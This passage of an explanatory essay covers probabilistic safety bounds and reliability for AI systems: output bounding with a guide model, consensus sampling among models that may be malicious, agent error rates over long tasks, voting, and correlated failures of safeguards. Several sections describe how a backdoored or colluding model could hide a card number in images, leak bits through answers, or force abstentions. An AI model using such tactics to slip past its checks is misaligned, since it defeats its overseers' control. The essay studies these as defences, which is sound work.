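The proof is short. Each draw produces y with probability L(y | prompt), and VALID accepts y only if this is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). By the union bound over T draws,

P(VALID returns y) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can push the probability above this bound. For example, suppose k is 5.35 and the guide model gives each token of a 20-token answer about tax fraud a probability of 0.01. Each token multiplies the bound by about 0.41, so with one draw the bound is about 2 × 10^(−8).

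In the medical test, Llama-3-8B wrote the answers, and the guide was a 184-million-parameter model that Emde and colleagues trained from scratch on medical questions and answers. The forbidden answers came from a general question-answering dataset with the medical topics removed. With one draw per question, VALID could guarantee that each forbidden answer in the dataset had a probability of at most 10^(−5), but it wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers.

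They also scored the system on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, and counted a question as correct only if VALID also accepted a full written answer to it:

| Bound on each forbidden answer | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^(−5) | 66.7% |
| 10^(−10) | 47.7% |

The bound applies to one exact wording at a time. A million different answers about tax fraud could each have probability 10^(−6), and the chatbot would then always give one of them without any answer exceeding the 10^(−5) bound. To bound the total, we would have to add up the bounds for every forbidden text. Emde and colleagues point out that this is infeasible, so they check the worst case in a finite dataset instead.

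A bound of 10^(−5) may not be strict enough, even for a single wording. At ten requests a second, an attacker who controlled every request could obtain that wording up to about 3,000 times a year. Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about 10^(−9) for a service of this size that can tolerate one such output a year.

The guide model doesn't read the prompt, so attacks on the prompt can't affect the bound, but the guide model also can't judge an answer in context. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to a question about tax returns, but VALID might also accept it as advice on how often to shower. A small guide model also often can't tell a sentence from its opposite, so VALID may keep a medical chatbot on the topic of medicine without stopping it from giving dangerous medical advice.

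### Consensus sampling

Some failures cannot be detected from the output alone. A model could hide a credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture so well that no efficient checker can find it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method for such cases that compares several models instead of using a checker. Both this method and VALID adapt a technique that Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak developed to stop models from reproducing copyrighted text.

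Suppose we have k models and believe that at least s of them are safe, but don't know which. Consensus sampling repeats these steps for up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If no round returns an output, the method abstains. With three models and s = 2, an output with probabilities 0.02, 0.025 and 0.03 has an acceptance ratio of 0.0225/0.025, or 90%. If the probabilities are 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.3, the ratio is about 0.15%. An output that only one model is likely to produce is therefore rarely accepted, whether that model is malicious or unusually good.

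To bound the risk, consider one round. The chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities. When we multiply this by the acceptance ratio, the denominator cancels:

P(a round returns y) = average of the s smallest probabilities of y

This is at most the average probability of y under any s models we choose. We can choose the s models with the lowest overall chance of an unsafe output, and add up over all unsafe outputs. The chance that a round returns something unsafe is then at most the average risk of the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, so by the union bound,

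risk of consensus sampling ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

The proof holds for any set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define that set or recognise its members. It also holds however the other k − s models behave.

The chance of abstention follows from the same formula. Let Z be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. Each round returns something with probability Z, so

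P(abstain) = (1 − Z)^R

For example, suppose two safe models and one malicious model answer a question that has three safe answers, A, B and C, and one unsafe answer, X:

| Answer | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Malicious model | Average of the two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.0995 |
| X | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

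Adding up the last column gives Z = 0.4005. If we simply picked a model at random, the answer would be unsafe 33.4% of the time. Consensus sampling does much better:

| Rounds | Abstains | Returns X | Guaranteed limit on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 22% | 0.20% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.25% | 1% |

The malicious model can't make X more likely in any round, because the two safe models already supply the two smallest probabilities. It can only cause more abstention by giving safe answers a probability of zero. If it copied safe model 1 instead, Z would be 0.9.

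Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule for combining the same models can abstain less often without a weaker worst-case guarantee.

### Tests with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from an open model, Janus-Pro-7B. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in its images. The altered images looked ordinary, but a program with the key recovered the number from all 150 of them. Picking a source at random would return an altered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned no altered images in 30 trials, and it abstained in 37% of trials with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

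The 30 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12%, although the theory implies that it is close to zero here. The test was also easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so any given image had the same probability under both. The third source always produced one fixed image for a given prompt and key, so every other image had a probability of zero under it. An ordinary image therefore has an acceptance ratio of 3/4, and Z is 1/2. The theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6%, which fit the results given the small number of trials.

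A second experiment, with random 64-bit strings, shows that the guarantee is relative to the safe models. One source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. Consensus sampling did little to suppress a one-bit secret, because a random string contains it half the time. It suppressed longer secrets more strongly, because the safe sources rarely produce them by chance.

The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that, with R rounds, unsafe models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or about 2.3 bits for four rounds, but someone who asks many questions could collect more.

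### Models have to overlap

Consensus sampling is only useful if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. The overlap of a group of models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any of them gives to that output. If a majority of the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s. In the example with answers A, B, C and X, the safe models' overlap is 0.8, so Z is at least 0.4 whatever the malicious model does. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstention is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% after ten rounds.

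Long texts can have far less overlap than this. Suppose two safe models differ only in how often they use an optional comma in lists. One uses it 50% of the time and the other 60%, independently each time. Their overlap is about 0.31 after 100 such choices and about 0.0014 after 1,000. A malicious model could then reduce Z to 0.0007, and we would need about 1,000 rounds to get an answer half the time. The limit on the risk would be 1,000 times the average risk of the safe models.

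Real models may do better because they tend to stick to whichever convention they have already used. But models trained with the same method had little overlap in earlier experiments by Vyas, Kakade and Barak, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation. Overlap is easier for short answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest that large models could give short hints to one small, trusted model, which would write the text.

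Another variant multiplies the acceptance ratio by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. With L = 10, acceptance becomes up to 1,024 times as likely, but the guarantee becomes 1,024 times weaker.

The method also depends on at least s models being safe on the given prompt. A backdoor would have to be in more than k − s models to defeat it. But some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) work on many models at once, and separately built models often make the same mistakes. If all the models are likely to give the same unsafe answer, consensus sampling will return it.

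### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical, and that malicious models can make this worse by giving safe answers very low probabilities. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps every rejected candidate. If all the rounds fail, it takes up to s candidates with the highest acceptance ratios, adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave each one, and returns the candidate with the largest total.

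The risk is now at most

R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that this last step returns something unsafe. The second term is the old chance of abstention multiplied by ρ. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats this term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with R. That is reasonable if Z is large, but with the long texts above, where Z is 0.0007, ten rounds still leave (1 − Z)^R at about 99%.

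In the example with answers A, B, C and X, consensus sampling with two rounds abstains 36% of the time and returns X 0.16% of the time. When both rounds fail, Reliable Consensus Sampling instead compares the two rejected candidates by their largest probability. The malicious model gives X a probability of 1, so the method returns X whenever X is one of the two. This happens often enough that it returns X about 29% of the time overall, which is little better than picking a model at random. With ten rounds, this comparison happens only 0.6% of the time, so Reliable Consensus Sampling rarely returns X.

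The experiments used probabilities from three Qwen models as the safe models and altered versions of them as the unsafe ones. The main measure was the share of requests that ended with a response from a safe model, so an abstention counted against a method as much as an unsafe response did. We can subtract to find how often the response came from an unsafe model:

| Setting and method | From a safe model | No answer | From an unsafe model |
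|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority: consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority: Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Colluding unsafe models: consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding unsafe models: Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

Reliable Consensus Sampling gave far more answers from safe models, but it also returned an answer from an unsafe model about twice as often. The better method depends on how much harm an abstention does. For a tutoring assistant, Reliable Consensus Sampling might be preferable. For an agent that can transfer money, abstaining is usually much better than returning a malicious answer.

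A further version learns from mistakes. When someone later judges an answer unsafe, this version identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and excludes it from similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models it identified were unsafe. But it can't learn from unsafe answers that nobody recognises, such as one containing a hidden message that nobody finds.

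## Failures along a long run of steps

An agent that repairs a program or books a trip takes many actions in a row, and one wrong action can spoil the result. If we treat an error at each step as a failure event, a run of T steps is clean only if it avoids all T events. The local lemma adds little here because we rarely doubt that a clean run exists. It is more useful to know how likely a single attempt is to be clean.

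Let hᵢ be the chance of an error at step i, given that every earlier step was right. The chance of a clean run is the product of all the factors (1 − hᵢ), however the steps depend on each other. If the steps are independent and have the same error rate h, this becomes

P(clean run) = (1 − h)^T

With h = 0.001, a run of 105 steps has no failures 90% of the time, a run of 693 steps has none half the time, and a run of 10,000 steps has none about once in 22,000 attempts.

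### A half-life for AI agents

The research organisation METR gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and measured how long people took to do the same tasks. It then estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that a constant error rate per minute of human working time explains the results. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it would have to get through two one-hour stretches in a row.

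The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considered the difference from 0.32 to be within the noise. He also drew exponential curves over the data for six agents. They fitted about as well as METR's curves, which have two adjustable parameters instead of one, but he did not formally compare them.

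Human success rates did not fit the model. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant error rate predicts about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they still completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The human results also combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. His essay *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on a new analysis of METR's data that used Weibull curves:

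P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k describes how the error rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

This makes a large difference at high reliability. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, a constant error rate implies that it completes 99% of 52-second tasks. With k = 0.6, tasks would have to be about three seconds long for it to complete 99% of them. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but it gives a task length for 99% success that is about twenty times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows these lengths with any confidence.

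### Easy tasks, hard tasks and repeated runs

A falling curve of success rate against task length can mislead because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes. The agent completes 45% of 40-minute tasks and 36% of 80-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, the second figure would be the square of the first, or only 20%. The error rate seems to fall with time, although it is constant within every task.

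Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we can't use curves like METR's to rule it out, however accurately we measure them. The same curve could arise even if the error rate rose within every task.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the error rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, two independent runs of a 40-minute task contain as many chances to fail as one run of an equally hard 80-minute task. Succeeding on both 40-minute runs should therefore be as common as succeeding once at 80 minutes, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. In the example, both happen 36% of the time. The single task that matches the success rate of two runs is more than twice as long if the error rate falls within a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

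Zhao applied this test to METR's records. For the strongest agents, the median ratio of the two lengths was about 1.3 in the older data release and 1.4 in the newer one, which suggests that error rates rise. No agent's 95% interval lay entirely above 2, so there is no sign of a falling rate. The evidence for a rising rate is weaker. When Zhao used runs from separate batches, the interval lay entirely below 2 for all five of the strongest agents in the older release, but for only three of five in the newer one. When Zhao used only the tasks in the newer release for which METR had timed people directly, the interval lay entirely below 2 for none of the ten strongest agents.

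The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a short one continued. A ratio below 2 could mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time. Researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the error rate at each step of a task that needs no planning. They gave a language model a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, added its number to a running total and reported the new total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

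Almost all the models got the first turn right. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To produce that result, a constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn, far higher than the rate on the first turn.

The extra errors could come from the length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the history was all correct, although larger models lost less. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Three models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history but still got worse as the share of errors rose.

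Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. One possible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more of them.

The effect disappeared in the versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because of their training, or because the software deletes their earlier reasoning from the conversation. Most leading models now reason this way, so the effect may be weaker in current agents. Sinha and colleagues found some evidence of it in more realistic tasks. They read published records of failed agent runs and estimated that something similar was involved in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. The estimate relies on their judgement of what led to each failure.

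Self-conditioning does not change the chance of a clean run, because it starts only after the first error. Suppose a model has a 1% error rate per step until its first mistake and 10% afterwards. Over 100 steps, it makes 4.3 errors on average, and 37% of runs are clean. Putting the average error rate of 4.3% into the formula for independent steps would predict only 1.2% clean runs, because the errors actually cluster in runs that already contain one. For a task that allows no errors, we should therefore measure the error rate after a correct history. Longer texts do reduce the chance of a clean run, because they raise the error rate even when there have been no earlier mistakes.

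### Recovering from a mistake

Many tasks let an agent undo a mistake, and in those tasks later errors matter a great deal. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Easy tasks may make both recovery and completion more likely, so we can't tell from these figures how much recovery itself helps. But they suggest that, for such tasks, it is better to define the failure event as an unrepaired error than as any error.

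Editing the history might prevent one error from causing others. In Sinha and colleagues' task, models did better when given only the most recent turns, because the task requires only the last total. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a software call that has just failed. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, but when a program replaced the text of the failed call with a description of what went wrong, the probability of repeating the call fell by a factor of about 500,000.

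However, deleting an error from the record does not undo its effects. If an agent has removed the wrong file, the file is still missing after we edit the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments on self-conditioning had no outside world in which errors could persist, and claims that cleaning the history hurts when errors do persist.

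Adding text can also cause errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a running count without errors over long runs, but when a block of irrelevant text appeared before every step, the count went wrong in every repetition of the experiment. This is a reason to give the model only what it needs for the current step.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called MAKER, which solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with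 up to five or six disks but failed completely with more.

MAKER calls a language model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that determines each move, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. No call includes the earlier conversation, so a long history can't build up.

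The system makes several independent calls for each move and takes a vote on their answers. Two replies count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and the system accepts an answer when it has k more votes than any other. It discards and replaces any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or doesn't have the required format, which is rejection sampling on a single step, based only on the reply's form.

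Meyerson and colleagues first estimated error rates and costs on a sample of moves. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, because it could reliably produce the full solution at the lowest cost, and set k to 3. The system then completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

### How voting reduces the error rate

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is

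p^(w + k) × (1 − p)^w

Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is

(1 − p)^(w + k) × p^w

The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever w is. This holds for every such pair of sequences, so it also holds for their totals, and

P(wrong answer wins) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

With p = 0.99, each additional vote of lead divides the error rate by about 99:

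| Lead k | Error rate per step | Expected errors in the task | Chance of a clean run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | 10^(−4577) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | 3 × 10^(−47) | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 98.9% | 4.1 |

Increasing the required lead by one vote is therefore enough for a task almost 100 times as long. Generating whole solutions until one is right would instead take about 10^4577 attempts. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was lower than in the table, roughly one in 1,000 for replies of normal length. At that rate, k = 3 leaves an expected 0.001 errors in the whole task.

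Voting is much less efficient when each call covers many steps, because a single reply has to get every step right. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with the same k and 99% accuracy per step, the whole task is 2.7 times as expensive with 100 steps per call and about 23,000 times as expensive with 1,000.

### When the votes are wrong together

Dependence between errors at different steps doesn't change the expected number of errors. But it does matter whether votes on the same step are independent and whether every step is easy enough.

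Suppose the model gets one particular move right only 40% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The right answer then wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and only 16% with k = 4. A single move like this among a million would ruin most runs but barely change the average accuracy.

Meyerson and colleagues looked for unusually hard moves by running the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves. It never got the same move wrong both times. But if only 50 of the task's million moves were unusually hard, a sample of 10,000 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. In the full task, some moves were much harder than others. If all moves had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened far more often when the system accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Even in the full run, which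 discarded such replies, one move needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer won.

Discarding suspicious replies helped mainly with the harder moves. The error rate jumped to about 10% for replies longer than about 700 tokens, but these were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average. Removing both these and the badly formatted replies, however, reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, to make the errors less alike, though different models also share some errors.

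A single clean run doesn't establish a high success rate, since a system that succeeds 5% of the time would still have one in every 20 attempts on average. The voting records are better evidence. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds, as the theory predicts, and the simpler rule of accepting the first answer to get three votes would also have solved the puzzle.

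The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every move has one right answer, so votes are easy to compare, and a short description of the disks contains all the information required for the next call. The prompt includes the strategy, and the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased. A short program can solve the puzzle without a language model, so the right answers are available for measuring error rates.

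Most work is harder to divide in this way. Someone still has to decide what the steps are, and if a step is to write a paragraph, two good replies will almost never match. Voting also improved a Gemma3 model only slightly in Sinha and colleagues' experiment with running totals. All the votes came from a model that had read the same conversation, including any earlier mistakes, so many votes were probably wrong for the same reason.

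### Checking a few steps at a time

A system can use checks that each cover several steps instead of repeating every step. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses such systems with methods from the theory of error-correcting codes. It divides a task into yes-or-no claims, such as "step 3 of this proof is valid". One agent judges each claim but sometimes abstains. The checks are sparse, meaning that each covers only a few claims, and a check may also fail to give a result.

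The system then deduces the missing answers. Suppose a proof has an arithmetic slip in step 3, and the agents for steps 3 and 4 both abstain. A test of steps 1 to 3 together fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are known to be valid, step 3 must be faulty. If a test of steps 2 and 4 passes, step 4 is valid. A passing test shows that every step it covers is valid, but a failing test identifies the faulty step only if the other steps it covers are already known to be valid.

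How many abstentions can such a system handle? The calculation is simplest for checks that report whether the number of true claims in a group is odd or even, which is the standard case in coding theory. Suppose each claim belongs to three checks, each check covers six claims and no check fails, so there are half as many checks as claims. Let a be the share of agents that abstain, and let x be the chance that a claim is still unresolved when we ignore one of its three checks. At first x equals a, and each round of deductions changes it to

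a × (1 − (1 − x)^5)²

This is because the claim stays unresolved only if its own agent abstained and each of the two remaining checks includes at least one other unresolved claim. If a is 0.3, x falls to 0.21, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.04, then quickly approaches zero. If a is 0.5, x levels off at about 0.45, and 43% of the claims are never resolved. In a large random network, almost complete success changes to widespread failure at a sharp threshold, here an abstention rate of about 43%.

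Even below the threshold, small groups of claims can remain unresolved. Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a proof are both undecided, and the only test that covers either of them covers both and fails. At least one of the steps is wrong, but the system can't determine which, and further rounds of messages won't help. Another test that covers step 5 but not step 6 could break up this group. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call an unresolved group like this a certificate-stopping set, and they give conditions under which added tests remove all the small ones.

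Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's theory assumes that agents and checks may give no answer but never a wrong one. If an agent wrongly reports that step 2 is valid, and the test of steps 1 to 3 fails because of that step, the system will identify step 3 as the faulty one, even if it is valid. A faulty program can also pass its tests. The theory does not cover these errors or correlated failures, such as an outage that stops many neighbouring checks at once.

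## Failures with a shared cause

A shared cause is one condition that raises the chance of many failures together. It can be an outage that stops many checks at once, an ambiguous specification, or a kind of input that every model handles badly. Even a rare shared cause can account for nearly all the times that every safeguard fails.

### One hidden condition

Suppose three safeguards protect an assistant against harmful requests: its training to refuse, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. On an ordinary harmful request, each safeguard fails with probability 0.001, independently of the others. But one harmful request in a hundred is in a language that none of the safeguards handles well, and then each fails with probability 0.5. The overall failure rate of each safeguard is

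0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006

A developer who multiplies these rates will expect all three to fail together about once in 4.7 million requests. They actually fail together once in 800 requests (0.01 × 0.5³), about 5,800 times as often.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 167 |
| 2 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 400 |
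| 3 | 1 in 4.7 million | 1 in 800 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.7 × 10^22 | 1 in 102,400 |

After the first safeguard, each additional one only roughly halves the risk. If one safeguard has failed, the request is probably in the difficult language, so the next safeguard fails 42% of the time instead of 0.6%.

The value of another safeguard therefore depends on how well it works when the shared cause of failure is present. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the rate of total failure to one request in 1,600. Adding a crude one that fails on 10% of requests in every language would reduce it to one in 8,000, a fifth of that rate, even though the crude safeguard fails about 17 times as often overall.

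### Taking the cause out of the graph

A shared cause also makes every pair of events positively correlated, so a valid dependency graph has to link every event to every other. If each event has a probability of 0.006, the symmetric form of the local lemma then covers at most 61 events, while the union bound covers up to 166.

If the cause only raises the chances of failure, and nothing else connects the events, the lopsided lemma still shows that a clean output exists. But the cause may also make some failures less likely, or the events may conflict with their neighbours for other reasons.

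The repair is to put the cause on the list as a failure event of its own, C, and apply the local lemma to the other events given that C does not happen:

P(no failures and no C) = P(no C) × P(no failures | no C)

Take 1,000 events with the probabilities above, and suppose that each depends on at most 20 others when the cause is absent. An average run has six failures, so the union bound fails. With every pair linked, the left-hand side of the symmetric condition is about 16, far above the limit of 1. Given that C does not happen, however, each event has probability 0.001, and

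e × 0.001 × 21 ≈ 0.057

The lemma now applies with every xᵢ equal to 0.00103. If C does not occur, the chance of no failures is at least 0.36, so at least 35% of all runs have no failures.

This works only if the dependency graph is still valid once we know that C did not happen. It is valid if one independent random choice decides whether C happens, and the other events depend on separate choices when it doesn't. Otherwise, ruling out C can create new dependence. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if we learn that they are not both heads, heads on one coin means tails on the other.

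We also have to know what the cause is. We can put several known causes on the list and use the union bound to put an upper limit on the chance that any of them is present, but an unknown cause still makes all the failures dependent on each other.

The assistant can't change the language of a user's request, so avoiding the cause may mean trying to recognise the language and refusing to answer. If it recognises 90% of these requests, all three safeguards fail on about one harmful request in 8,000, the same rate as with the crude fourth safeguard.

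### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority output. The method depends on the assumption that programs written independently will also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

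*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment's design. Students at two universities wrote the versions in Pascal, and the two groups did not communicate with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Every version then ran on the same million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

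Knight and Leveson found that the programs were individually very reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered an explanation in 1985, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adapts to AI systems that write and check code. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let b(x) be the chance that one component fails on input x, and t(x) the chance that another does. If the two are independent on each particular input, then

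P(both fail) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both components. For two of the safeguards in the example, the product of the averages is 0.000036 and the covariance is 0.002465, so the covariance accounts for nearly 99% of their joint failures. The covariance can be negative if each component does well on the inputs that are hard for the other. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that, for this reason, components built with deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

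Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these 48, 27 made no errors on the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429.

The count of 429 understates the dependence, because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or many do. The published figures imply that the same 18 programs failed on each of 419 inputs. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain the points if they lie almost in a line.

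Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If failures had been independent, the group average would have been about 0.3. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, while no group of three failed on more than 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but any group with at least two of the 18 programs still failed on all 419 shared inputs.

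The experiment used a single specification, but a broader study also found evidence of dependent failures. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Voting among five programs raised the average share that were correct from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain they calculated for independent failures. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the calculated gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

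The calculation of how well a vote among independent models would do treats all tests within a problem as equally hard. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from difficult tests rather than from similarity between the models. Either way, anyone who relies on the vote loses the same protection.

### Language models with the same wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions make it possible to compare many more models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer:

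| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger group and 2.2 in the smaller. In a regression on the smaller group, predicted agreement was also 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two leading models from different companies may therefore be less diverse than they seem.

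These rates measure whether the models choose the same wrong answer, not how often both are wrong. Both measures matter for a majority vote, but a stack of safeguards depends only on whether every safeguard fails. Accurate models tend to miss only the harder questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer, so some of the link between accuracy and agreement could come from the questions.

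Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which comes closer to measuring simultaneous failure. Each of 20 firms picked one of 20 models at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% had none. Not all of these rejections were errors, because every firm used the same job description, and perfectly accurate rankings would have excluded the same 75% everywhere. Some firms would also have picked the same model by chance.

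Shared errors can cancel most of the benefit of a majority vote among many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. The models were right on about 75% of the questions on average, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The majority answer was right on 84.3%. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been right on about 98%. On questions that models got wrong, an average of 87% of the models that failed chose the same wrong option.

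Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. The vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, so it would help someone who didn't know in advance which model was best. It also gave the weakest models as much influence as the strongest.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group collectively knows the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time.

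For some questions, the shared cause of failure was in the test. Several of the hardest questions asked about a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling more recent than the models' training data. One had an answer option that contradicted itself.

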